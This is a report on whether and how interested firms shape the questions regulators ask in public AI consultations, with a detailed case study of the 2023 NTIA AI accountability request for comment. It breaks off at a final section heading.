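# How interested firms shape which AI questions regulators ask in public consultations

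## How a public consultation works and who writes its questions

In a public consultation, a public body publishes questions or a draft and invites anyone to respond in writing. Governments consult before they make rules, settle on a strategy, issue guidance or decide to do nothing. Since 2020 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have consulted on artificial intelligence (AI). They have asked how to hold developers to account, whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, on what terms developers may train models on copyrighted books and music, and which existing rules to cut.

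Officials write the questions in a public consultation. Companies, universities, campaign groups, private citizens and trade associations, which speak for many firms in one industry, send in answers. Officials choose what to ask, how to word it and which answers to offer. These choices, which this report calls question selection, determine much of what everyone else then discusses. A firm that could influence them would have less need to win arguments later, since the ones it wanted to avoid might never come up. Showing whether firms have done this with AI requires evidence from each consultation, not just a plausible story.

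### From the first meeting to the final document

Officials usually begin by talking to people they know or who ask to see them. They then draft a notice or questionnaire, colleagues comment on it, and someone senior approves it. The comment period follows publication and can last from a week to three months. Staff read and summarise the replies, and the public body issues its final document, which may be a binding rule, a report or a plan.

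*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) follows AI consultations in three countries through most of these stages. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on 1 June 2023 and took submissions until 4 August. It also held roundtables and an online town hall, received 510 submissions, and published an interim response in January 2024. Colombia's science ministry consulted academics and industry leaders before releasing a draft AI roadmap in late January 2024. The public then had just over a week to comment, and 73 people did. The final roadmap appeared six days after the deadline with the draft's structure and content intact, though the ministry maintained that the comments had improved the text. Six days is little time to rethink a national plan, so the people the ministry consulted before releasing the draft probably influenced it more than the 73 commenters did.

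Colombia is an extreme case of a common pattern. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski write in *Democratizing Rule Development* that US agencies make many of their most important decisions before they publish a proposal, a period that scholars have treated as a "black box". Changing course after publication is hard because staff have already spent months on the proposal. US courts also expect a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so an agency that changes the rule too much may have to run a second round of comments.

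### What the law requires

In the US, the procedure for making binding rules is called notice and comment. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice that cites its legal authority and gives either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It then lets interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. It must consider the relevant material and state the basis and purpose of the rule it adopts. Courts have added to these requirements and may overturn a rule if the agency gives no reasoned response to important comments.

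Agencies that must respond to public comments don't have to agree with them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment.

Most US consultations on AI have come earlier than this and carry less legal weight. Agencies use requests for comment, requests for information and notices of inquiry to ask for views before they have proposed a binding rule, when the Act's duties do not yet apply. The agency's notice and the comments it receives go into a public file called a docket. Tran and colleagues assembled forty AI dockets that drew a government response, and the responses they give as examples are guidance documents, white papers and reports. The Act also exempts general statements of policy from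 notice and comment. An agency could therefore ask about liability, receive a thousand letters about lost jobs, and publish a report on liability that never mentions jobs, and the letter-writers would have no ground for complaint under the Act.

These early requests are no less important. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski surveyed 43 federal agencies and looked closely at 21, and officials repeatedly told them that requests for information were useful. Agencies know least about a problem at the start and are most open to new information then. Someone who answers early has a better chance of changing the direction of policy, but has no right to an explanation if the agency doesn't follow their advice. The Act gives outsiders one formal way to raise a subject that officials have not. Anyone may petition for a new rule, and the agency has to reply, although courts rarely hold it to a deadline.

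In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws and runs the consultations on them. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for its staff, describes who writes the questions. The department in charge drafts them, a group drawn from other departments reviews them, and the Commission's Secretariat-General gives approval. The main instruments differ in how much they leave to the respondent:

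- A call for evidence is a document of three or four pages that gives the Commission's understanding of a problem and its possible solutions. Anyone may comment freely, for four weeks if the document stands alone.
- An open questionnaire, which the Commission calls a public consultation, puts set questions to anyone who cares to answer, normally for twelve weeks. Proposals that need a formal impact assessment must generally have one.
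- A targeted consultation goes to defined groups, and officials may restrict it to people they have picked.

The manual also provides for exploratory consultations, held before the Commission has committed to any initiative. Officials direct these at those who "have the information", who on a technical subject will often be firms. The Commission acknowledges that these consultations may contribute to its agenda-setting, meaning its choice of which issues to consider.

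Once there is a draft law, anyone can comment on it in a free-text box. EPHA (2025), a public health alliance, points out that this gives more freedom than a questionnaire and that civil society groups use it less. The Commission does not have to reply to anyone individually at any stage, but it must publish a factual summary, normally within eight weeks of the close of a public consultation, and later a report on how far it took the responses into account. A US agency that issues a request for information has to do less than this for the people who respond.

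The European Commission is now changing these rules. In its policy paper of 28 April, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it promised to try to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire, with targeted consultations as necessary. If it runs other consultations on the same initiative, it may cut the twelve weeks by up to six. In very urgent cases it may set aside the usual standards. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the objection that this could make consultation, a treaty obligation, a matter of discretion. ClientEarth's *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) had argued in February that targeted consultations cannot replace public ones. Fewer public consultations would give more weight to targeted ones, in which officials choose the participants.

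### One subject, three wordings

Suppose a labour ministry consults on software that employers use to sort job applications. One respondent, a warehouse worker whom such software has rejected forty times, thinks a human should read every application.

The ministry might ask an open question: "What is your experience of this software, and what, if anything, should the government do about it?" The worker describes his forty rejections and asks for a human reader, a proposal the ministry may not have thought of.

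A consultation might also offer fixed options: "Which measure would best make the software fair: a voluntary code, certification by the industry, or guidance for employers?" A worker who wants a human reader can't choose one from this list. He picks certification because it sounds most like a check on somebody, and the summary lists him as a supporter of industry certification.

Or the question might assume that faster adoption is desirable, as in "How can the government help employers adopt this software faster while keeping applicants' trust?" If the worker disputes that assumption, an official may file his reply as off topic. If he answers the question as asked and suggests that employers explain their rejections, he contributes an idea to a plan for faster adoption, even though his opinion is the same in both cases.

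In its staff manual, the European Commission warns that the drafting of questions can introduce bias and that answer options can exclude useful points. It recommends balanced scales, an "other" option and a text box for explanations. Fixed options are still useful because people can answer them quickly and officials can count the results, whereas open answers in two dozen languages take a long time to read. Open questions can also give an advantage to participants who send statistics, such as the company that sells the sorting software. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski draw on research which found that regular participants in US rulemaking submit data and structured argument, while newcomers tell personal stories that officials may not be prepared to hear.

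The assumption built into a question can favour any industry. A ministry that asks how a scheme for licensing copyrighted works to AI developers should operate has already accepted the main argument of publishers and record labels, while one that asks how a copyright exemption should operate has accepted the developers' argument. Banks and retailers that buy AI systems are interested firms too, and these groups often want opposite things.

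Real consultation questions can presuppose something without looking slanted. In January 2026 the Commission issued the call for evidence that led to its April paper. The EU Retail Platform's notice of it, *Call for Evidence on the Communication on Better Regulation* (2026), listed three issues, the first being how to reconcile evidence-based policymaking with "the need for urgent action". Anyone who answers on those terms has accepted that the need exists. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, did not accept it. Its response, *Safeguarding democratic lawmaking* (2026), referred to a "false sense of urgency".

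### Four checks

The claim that firms shape the questions becomes testable if one asks the same things of every consultation:

1. Whom did officials hear before they published the questions?
2. What do the questions presuppose or leave out?
3. Who answered, and what did they raise that nobody had asked about?
4. What did the final document take up?

The questions in the European Commission's call for evidence assumed urgency. The Commission counted 288 replies, including 100 from business associations and 22 from companies, compared with 65 from non-governmental organisations and 29 from EU citizens. Respondents asked for consultation and assessment to continue as far as possible, even in emergencies. The April paper kept the fast procedure but added minimum requirements, so critics got some of what they wanted, but not what they cared about most.

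The Commission had its own reason to include urgency in the question, so none of this shows that business put it there. According to The Good Lobby, a campaign group, the European Ombudsman found in November 2025 that the Commission had breached good administration by citing urgency to skip consultation and impact assessment on a package of deregulation. After such a finding, the Commission might well ask, even without lobbying, how to reconcile evidence with speed. Firms and officials can want the same thing independently, so only evidence about what happened before publication can show whether firms influenced the question.

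That evidence is the hardest to get. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2014 that agencies not restrict private contacts before they propose a rule, because early conversations help officials gather essential information and write better proposals. Under the recommendation, disclosing these contacts is optional, but once a proposed rule is out, agencies should disclose who met whom and what they discussed. A request for information that ends in a report never produces a proposed rule, so the recommended disclosure never begins.

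Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski describe a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of ninety US Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on hazardous air pollutants. Before the proposals came out, industry had on average at least 170 times as many recorded informal communications with the agency as public interest groups had. The researchers could count these contacts only because the agency had filed them. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since the statute ties these standards to technology that plants already use and the agency needed data from the plants.

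The EU's written rules are better, since the Commission's manual tells departments to announce targeted and exploratory consultations on their websites and to publish the contributions or an account of them. A Euronews article (2026) nevertheless called on the Commission to publish minutes of its meetings with stakeholders and summaries of its targeted consultations. Without such records, an investigator has to rely on officials' calendars, emails released under freedom-of-information laws, or a dated company memo whose phrases appear in the published questions. A matching phrase is weak evidence of influence if it was already common in the trade press.

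## What research on lobbying, capture and framing predicts

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, treated politics in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) as partly a competition for space on a crowded agenda. Political opponents, unlike debating teams, rarely agree in advance on what the issues are, since whoever settles that has gone some way towards winning. Schattschneider therefore called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". By leaving a human reader off its list of options, the labour ministry defined the alternatives, so nobody needed to argue against the worker who wanted one.

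### Keeping issues off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized researchers for looking for power only where someone was making a decision. Those researchers missed what the paper calls "nondecision-making", which is limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A public consultation is one of those procedures. The comments in a docket show which arguments lost, but not which questions officials cut while drafting the consultation.

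Bachrach and Baratz set a strict test for power, which a missing issue alone does not meet. The two sides must want different things, and one must give way because it fears losing something it values more than what it gives up. In their example, a sentry levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power.

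In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, a firm exercises power if an official wanted strict rules and dropped them because the firm threatened to build its data centres abroad. If the official already wants companies to adopt AI quickly, a software firm does not exercise power by asking for the same thing. Bachrach and Baratz use "influence" only for cases without a threat, and most of what firms do around a consultation, such as meetings, briefings and long submissions, would count as influence at most.

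They also warn against counting successes as a measure of influence. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have an excellent record but may have no power over Congress. Similarly, a trade association that asks only for what it judges ministers are ready to give will see its requests in the final document year after year, whether or not it influenced them.

### Capture, and why it is hard to prove

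In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. He argued that firms usually want rules that keep out rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices more than they want cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that will expect a share. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices and spared refiners from sharing a subsidy with new refineries.

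Informed voters would reject such a scheme if they voted on it directly, so Stigler had to explain how industries get the policies they want in a democracy. Carrigan and Coglianese set out his reasoning, which owes much to the economist Mancur Olson, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and pay for lobbying, while millions of voters who each lose a little have no reason to learn about the policy. The same imbalance can arise in consultations. A company whose costs depend on the answer to one question will pay lawyers to write it, while most of the people affected won't know the question was asked.

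Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve it at the public's expense, though the article never uses the phrase. His own evidence was thin. In one test he compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, roads were better and the average railway haul was longer. These factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so Stigler took the tighter limits in short-haul states as a sign that railways had got what they wanted.

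Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long railway hauls may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about road safety could have set the same limits. A rule that matches an industry's wishes therefore may or may not result from capture, and the same is true of a consultation question. There is also no agreed way to tell whether capture has occurred. An article in ProMarket lists the lack of metrics for identifying capture, and of qualified people to apply them without bias, among the obstacles to preventing it.

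In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. This excludes bad policies that no company asked for and good policies that companies lobbied for. The claim that firms shape consultation questions is narrower. It needs evidence of influence, but researchers can examine it without first deciding whether a different question would have served the public better. People disagree about what AI policy should achieve, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

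The theory also leaves open which questions firms would want. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's version to AI. He expects large technology companies to shape new rules in ways that protect them from competitors, which is one reason he would leave most problems to existing general law. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead about weak rules or none. Only three raised the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A firm may therefore want regulators to ask about licensing its rivals, or to avoid any question that could lead to licensing. Publishers and record labels also want rules, in their case ones that would bind AI developers.

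Even a firm with no allies in government can gain an advantage by sending regulators a lot of material. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, attributes this to US law more than to any scheme by industry. Congress and the courts never required participants to filter their material, so participants err on the side of sending too much. A company that may later sue wants every objection on file, and the agency has to deal with all of it. Wagner wrote in a shorter 2011 version that nothing in administrative law ensures that other participants can keep up with the technicalities.

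This pressure should be weaker in most AI consultations, because an agency that issues a request for information has no duty to answer the replies. The interviews fit that expectation. An expert brought up information overload in only one of them, citing the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information capture could still happen in a milder form if officials short of time and expertise rely on whoever explains the technology most fully.

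### Measuring influence on rules

Researchers first tried to measure business influence on US rules by using public documents, namely the proposal, the comments and the final text. *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Marissa Golden, 1998) followed about ten rules at three federal agencies. Businesses submitted a large share of the comments, but Golden found that the agencies' changes did not consistently favour them.

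Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different result with a larger sample in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and showed no such tendency towards other commenters. The larger sample makes this the stronger evidence, though it doesn't show why business did better. Officials may have favoured companies, or companies may have sent comments that were easier to act on, naming a specific clause to change and giving data to justify it.

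Both studies start from the published proposal, so they measure how much comments changed a text that officials had already written. Anything a firm got into the proposal beforehand would not appear as a change. Love's finding that cited comments usually did not lead to changes in the binding text has the same limit, since it may mean either that nobody had influence or that those who did had used it before the proposal was published.

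Susan Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) examines lobbying before a rule is proposed. Drawing on government documents and a survey of interest groups, she concluded that off-the-record contact at this stage could affect what went into a rule and keep items out. Keeping items out is close to the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described. Groups' own reports are weak evidence because a lobbyist may overrate the importance of a conversation that an official has forgotten, but few other people know the conversation took place.

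European research also addresses framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, and therefore some solutions, seem the relevant ones. In *Framing in Context* (2015), Heike Klüver, Christine Mahoney and Marc Opper studied how interest groups lobby the European Commission. They found that a group's choice of frame depended on what kind of group it was and on which Commission department was in charge. A company might therefore describe the same proposal as a matter of jobs to one department and of consumer choice to another. Adriana Bunea's *Designing Stakeholder Consultations* (2017) treats the design of a consultation as something that can reinforce or reduce bias. If both studies are right, a firm has reason to learn what officials care about before it writes, and the format officials choose can matter before anyone has answered.

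### AI companies and the policy agenda

Studies of AI policy describe these mechanisms more fully than they can prove them. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former US congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were in the EU and the UK. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9.

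The interviewees described several ways this works. Companies hold workshops and presentations for policymakers on which AI harms matter most. According to an AI ethics researcher, they draw attention to chatbots and image generators, which leaves less for policing, surveillance and military uses. They also publish their own safety practices. One expert thought that announcements such as the developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about testing and safeguards, in effect set the agenda for regulation. Any of these activities could influence a consultation. For example, an official who has spent a day discussing five harms may well write questions about those five.

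Technical detail can also narrow a debate. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this with arguing against the military over its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank added that this turns a political issue in which many groups have a stake into a technocratic one. Wei and colleagues note that governments need technical expertise and that voluntary safety policies can do good, so they don't treat all of this as sinister.

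When a trade association speaks for a whole industry, policymakers may take its position for a consensus. A researcher at a technical organisation called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence. Larger companies may have more say over an association's position, so apparent agreement among hundreds of firms could be the preference of a few.

The number 15 measures how widely these experts held a belief. The interviewer showed them a table of mechanisms that included agenda-setting and asked which were most relevant, which probably produced more mentions than an open question would have. No current employee of a general-purpose AI developer took part. The study doesn't trace any policy from a workshop to a published text, and most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though they worried about how much influence industry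 had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used press reports instead of interviews in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political contributions to ethics washing, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that, in their view, serve to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Someone reading a consultation document could check it for these assumptions.

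The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that team members had shared with one another because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search around three international AI summits. They found lobbying in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article independently, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the evidence and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a shared classification, but the low initial agreement shows that identifying capture in a news story takes a lot of judgement.

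Of the 27 mechanisms of capture that Birhane and colleagues count, "government adopting industry framing" is particularly hard to interpret. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. If a party campaigns on competitiveness, wins, and repeats its slogan in office while companies use the same language, a coder could record an instance of capture without knowing from the article who took the language from whom. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about this. Their study is descriptive, and they say that their results do not reveal whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

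In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses and senators both repeated three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it because they carry American values. Leach argues that these ideas made some options, such as slowing development, look unfeasible before anyone had examined them.

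In some of Leach's evidence, the executive speaks before the senator, as the argument requires. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, hoped that AI might one day help to cure cancer and added that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. But Leach also pairs an executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who had said at the first that there was no way to put it back. Booker used this common image first, so he can't have taken it from the executive's testimony.

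Senators choose their witnesses, so a hearing is less open than a public consultation. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, though the paper gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another. At the hearing on the future of journalism, by contrast, the interested firms were publishers and broadcasters. The witnesses were representatives of two media trade associations, the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and a journalism professor.

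### Four predictions and a rival explanation

The research suggests what one should find in AI consultations if firms do shape the questions:

1. Firms have most influence before publication. Their proposals should appear in drafts, or in the first published questions, more often than comments change anything afterwards. A consultation that officials drafted without hearing from firms, and then rewrote after firms commented, would count against this.
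2. The questions take a policy direction as given and ask about means. They should ask how to speed adoption, license works or reduce burdens, and seldom whether to do so. An open question about whether the government should act at all, with room to say no, would be a counterexample.
3. Firms fit their framing to the government in office. One company should ask successive governments for much the same thing and give each a different reason, such as safety under one and competition with China under the next. If its requests change as much as its reasons, the company may have changed its mind, or settled for what it could get.
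4. Issues that mainly individuals raise drop out. Many people should write about a concern that the questions ignored, and the final document should ignore it as well. This would mean little if the public body had no authority over the matter, or if the comments gave it nothing to work with, a possibility that the evidence in Tran and colleagues' forty dockets helps to assess.

Yet a simpler explanation is that elected governments choose a direction and firms that stand to gain agree with it. For example, a party promises growth through AI, or protection for musicians, and wins an election. The minister then tells officials to ask how to deliver it. The firms that will profit send supportive replies in the government's own vocabulary, and officials set aside letters about other subjects because the minister has already decided what the consultation is for.

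On this account, the second, third and fourth predictions would hold even if no firm had shaped a question, but the first would not. Any test of whether firms shaped the questions therefore has to rely mainly on evidence from before publication.

The best evidence of influence would come from a case in which the government and the firms initially wanted different things. If an early draft asked about mandatory testing, a developer objected in a dated letter, and the published version asked about voluntary testing, influence would be the natural explanation, unless the minister had ordered the change for another reason. If the government had announced its direction before the firms lobbied for it, agreement becomes a more likely explanation, though a company may have helped write the election programme.

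A change of government provides another test if the same firms make the same requests before and after it. If the questions change direction under the new ministers, politicians probably chose that direction. If a phrase or an answer option from a trade association survives under governments that agree on little else, the association's role is worth investigating, though civil servants who kept their jobs might also have kept the phrase.

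Disputes between industries are also useful evidence, because a general sympathy for business can't explain why a consultation on copyright starts from the developers' preferred option instead of the record labels', or the reverse. Something more specific must explain the choice, perhaps a minister's belief that one industry will bring more growth, or a series of meetings.

Both explanations can be true of a single consultation, with politicians choosing the goal and firms suggesting how to reach it. An election programme may promise faster adoption of AI, but it won't specify the answer options for a consultation question, which firms may then suggest.

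## The 2023 US consultation on AI accountability

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued a request for public comment on how to hold the makers and users of AI systems to account. NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It does not regulate AI companies, so it planned to use the answers to write a report.

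In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, NTIA set out 34 questions in six groups:

- Accountability objectives (questions 1 to 8): what audits, assessments and certifications are for, which harms they can deal with, and whether they might backfire or hold back US developers.
- Existing resources and models (9 to 14): what checks companies already run, and what to learn from financial auditing, privacy, cybersecurity and human rights reviews.
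- Accountability subjects (15 to 19): whom to check along the chain from developer to customer, when, how often, and how far this should depend on risk.
- Accountability inputs and transparency (20 to 23): what records to keep, how outsiders get access to data, and how to report results.
- Barriers to effective accountability (24 to 29): costs, trade secrets, missing standards, and the lack of a federal law on privacy or AI.
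- Accountability policies (30 to 34): what the government should require, fund or encourage.

NTIA noted that people use the terms "assessment" and "audit" loosely. They often call a company's own review of its system an assessment, and an outsider's review against accepted benchmarks an audit.

### What NTIA took for granted

NTIA began by asking what audits, assessments and certifications are for, and most of its other questions concerned how to make them work. This focus suits someone who worries that a hiring tool discriminates, since an audit might reveal the discrimination. It is less useful to an illustrator who objects to a company training an image generator on her drawings, because she would still object even if an auditor found the generator accurate, secure and unbiased.

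NTIA considered checks on AI systems before release as well as after. At the consultation's launch in Pittsburgh, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, asked which certifications systems need before deployment and what testing the public should expect before release (Davidson, 2023, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). Ellen Goodman, an NTIA adviser, spoke at the same event of assuring people that a system is trustworthy before deployment "and then on an ongoing basis" (Hendrix, 2023, *NTIA Launches “AI Accountability Request for Comment”*). But NTIA mostly took for granted that companies would deploy their systems and that checking them was the way to manage the risks.

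The consultation left respondents some room to disagree. In the preamble, NTIA acknowledged that the right course in some contexts would be "not deploying AI systems at all". It asked whether accountability practices can have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards", and what role government policy should have, "if any". It also invited comments on relevant questions it had not asked. A respondent who thought audits were a distraction could say so under question 1.

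NTIA did not ask about people losing their jobs to AI, though one question covered workers' health and safety. It also did not ask whether developers should need permission to train on copyrighted work. NTIA brought up intellectual property only to ask whether it helps or impedes accountability, for instance when a company cites trade secrets to keep auditors out. When NTIA listed eight goals that accountability measures might serve, it put preventing harmful discrimination first and included neither jobs nor copyright.

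In his speech, Davidson named jobs among AI's risks but said it was too early to determine AI's effect on them, according to Rai's student newspaper report, *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*. He recalled that people had once expected calculators to put employees out of work. An official who thinks it is too early to judge the effect on jobs has his own reason to leave them out of a questionnaire, whatever companies want.

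### Contact before publication

There is no known record of NTIA discussing the questions with an AI company before it published them. The notice cites only one listening session, which was held at the White House in September 2022 and was about technology platforms. Kern (2022) reported that nine senior advisers to President Biden attended, and that the White House used the occasion to call on Congress to remove a law shielding platforms from liability. Next TV's *White House Issues Core Principles for Big Tech Reform* names two of the outside participants: Mitchell Baker, chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Axios' *White House lists 6 ways to hold tech platforms accountable* (2022) says the session gathered "experts and critics of tech platforms' power". Mozilla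 is a technology company with its own interests, but the large AI developers could not have used this meeting to set the agenda for an inquiry into themselves.

In the footnotes of its Federal Register notice, NTIA cited Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, Google's Model Card Toolkit and the engine maker Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework as examples of existing tools. For its list of obstacles to auditing, it cited the British government publication *Industry Temperature Check*. This could be a mild example of what Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, in which companies set the agenda by publishing their safety practices.

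The footnotes are also evidence against a corporate origin. NTIA particularly wanted views on nine proposals, including mandatory impact assessments and mandatory audits, and cited mainly academic papers for them. The only company publication it cited there was a post by Twitter about rewards for people who found bias in its algorithm.

NTIA's focus on audits had a more immediate source in the government's own documents. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that refers to independent and third-party audits. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, also covers audits and assessments. Companies commented heavily on that framework while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing it, so they could have influenced NTIA's questions indirectly through it. Showing that would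 require comparing NIST's drafts with the comments it received.

NTIA had no duty to log such contacts, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none took place. According to the footnotes, officials consulted their sources between October 2022 and April 2023, so any evidence of contact would probably date from those months.

### Who answered, and what worried them

After the deadline on 12 June, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Goodman (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which NTIA produced from the consultation, that about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations made up about 48% of the organisations, advocacy groups 37% and research bodies 15%, so business submitted only about 6% of all comments.

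The fullest analysis of the individual comments is *The need for trust*, which covers about 1,200 of them. It comes from Imbue, an AI company that had also submitted a comment. Imbue's researchers considered asking a language model what concerns each comment expressed, but found yes-or-no questions more reliable. To check the model, Imbue's staff answered the same questions for a sample of comments, and crowd workers answered them for a much larger set. The researchers compared the answers and reworded the questions and prompts until they were fairly confident in the results.

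This is a sensible way to read a large docket, but the model could not find concerns that Imbue had left off its list of questions. The researchers also used the human answers to improve the prompts, so those answers are a less independent test than a fresh sample would have been. The model also struggled with comments that contained graphics or were not in English.

Imbue found that intellectual property and personal economic harm, such as losing work, dominated the list of concerns. Deepfakes and misinformation came up much less often. Discrimination, the first item on NTIA's list of goals, ranked far down. Three quarters of the individuals called for regulation. Two thirds described harm to some group, but only 9% described harm to themselves.

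Artists were overrepresented among these respondents. About 21% described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce, which probably helps explain why copyright ranked so high. That doesn't excuse leaving copyright out of the report, since everyone who answers a public consultation is self-selected, including companies.

Imbue's account of the organisations needs more caution because Imbue may well be right about its rivals but isn't a neutral judge of them. In a companion analysis, *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue's researchers criticised "risk-based" regulation, under which the strictness of the rules depends on how dangerous a system is, for favouring companies over people seeking compensation. They counted 20 corporations that used the phrase, and Imbue was the only one opposed.

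The ranking of individuals' worries is better supported, because an NTIA employee read every comment and reached much the same result. Goodman reports that about 47% of individual commenters, nearly 600 people, objected to developers training on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. That is more than three times the number of organisations that submitted comments.

### Who accepted the framing

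The companies and trade associations were mostly content with the questions. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) welcomed NTIA's decision to frame the discussion as an "ecosystem" of accountability. The Software and Information Industry Association, which represents more than 450 companies, commended NTIA on "a robust set of essential questions" (SIIA, 2023). Researchers at Princeton CITP (2023), a centre for technology policy, were just as complimentary and called the questions "rich". Such praise is a common courtesy from respondents who want their comments to be read.

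The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's main business lobby, recommended risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. It had published the same advice on 9 March, five weeks before NTIA asked how accountability measures should vary with risk. This timing is weak evidence that the Chamber influenced the question, because the EU had already built its draft AI Act around levels of risk and NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework.

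SIIA liked the questions but wanted to narrow the subject. It asked NTIA to adopt a definition of accountability that US and EU officials had agreed on that May. In SIIA's view, the definition left out legal liability and redress for people injured by AI systems, a limit it called "critical". It thought self-assessment and more transparency would be enough for most systems, and it opposed uniform requirements for external audits or government approval before sale. For high-risk systems, it wanted each sector's regulator to choose the measures. If SIIA had influenced the questions beforehand, at least some of these limits would probably appear in them, but NTIA asked about the role of courts and the lack of federal legislation.

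Companies also disagreed about what to ask for. In the footnotes of NTIA's report, Goodman lists OpenAI and the Chamber among those favouring voluntary measures, although OpenAI was also considering required risk assessments for highly capable models. Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license the most general models. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells audits, wanted to require companies to disclose any outside assurance or say they had none. Audit firms may have had more to gain than AI developers from a consultation about auditing, though nothing indicates that they suggested it.

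Two civil society groups pushed for stronger measures on the same subject. In its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the consultation and wanted mandatory audits and certifications, but argued that these would have no meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable remedies. It made this argument in reply to a question NTIA had asked. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, argued for a separate government body to deal with AI.

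In August 2023, two months after the consultation deadline, three groups critical of the large technology companies (Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC) warned that frameworks relying mainly on auditing "tend to further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses. NTIA quoted the passage in a footnote to its report. EPIC had already taken part in the process. Its senior counsel sat on the launch panel with a Mozilla fellow and a safety executive from the self-driving company Aurora, according to Pitt Cyber's *AI Accountability Policies*.

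Critics make a serious argument that an audit may protect a company from tougher rules if the company can choose its auditor, help write the standard and publish a favourable result. The usual reply is that audits and law depend on each other, because regulators can't enforce a ban on discrimination, for example, unless somebody examines the system. NTIA ended up close to this view.

### Audits and copyright in the final report

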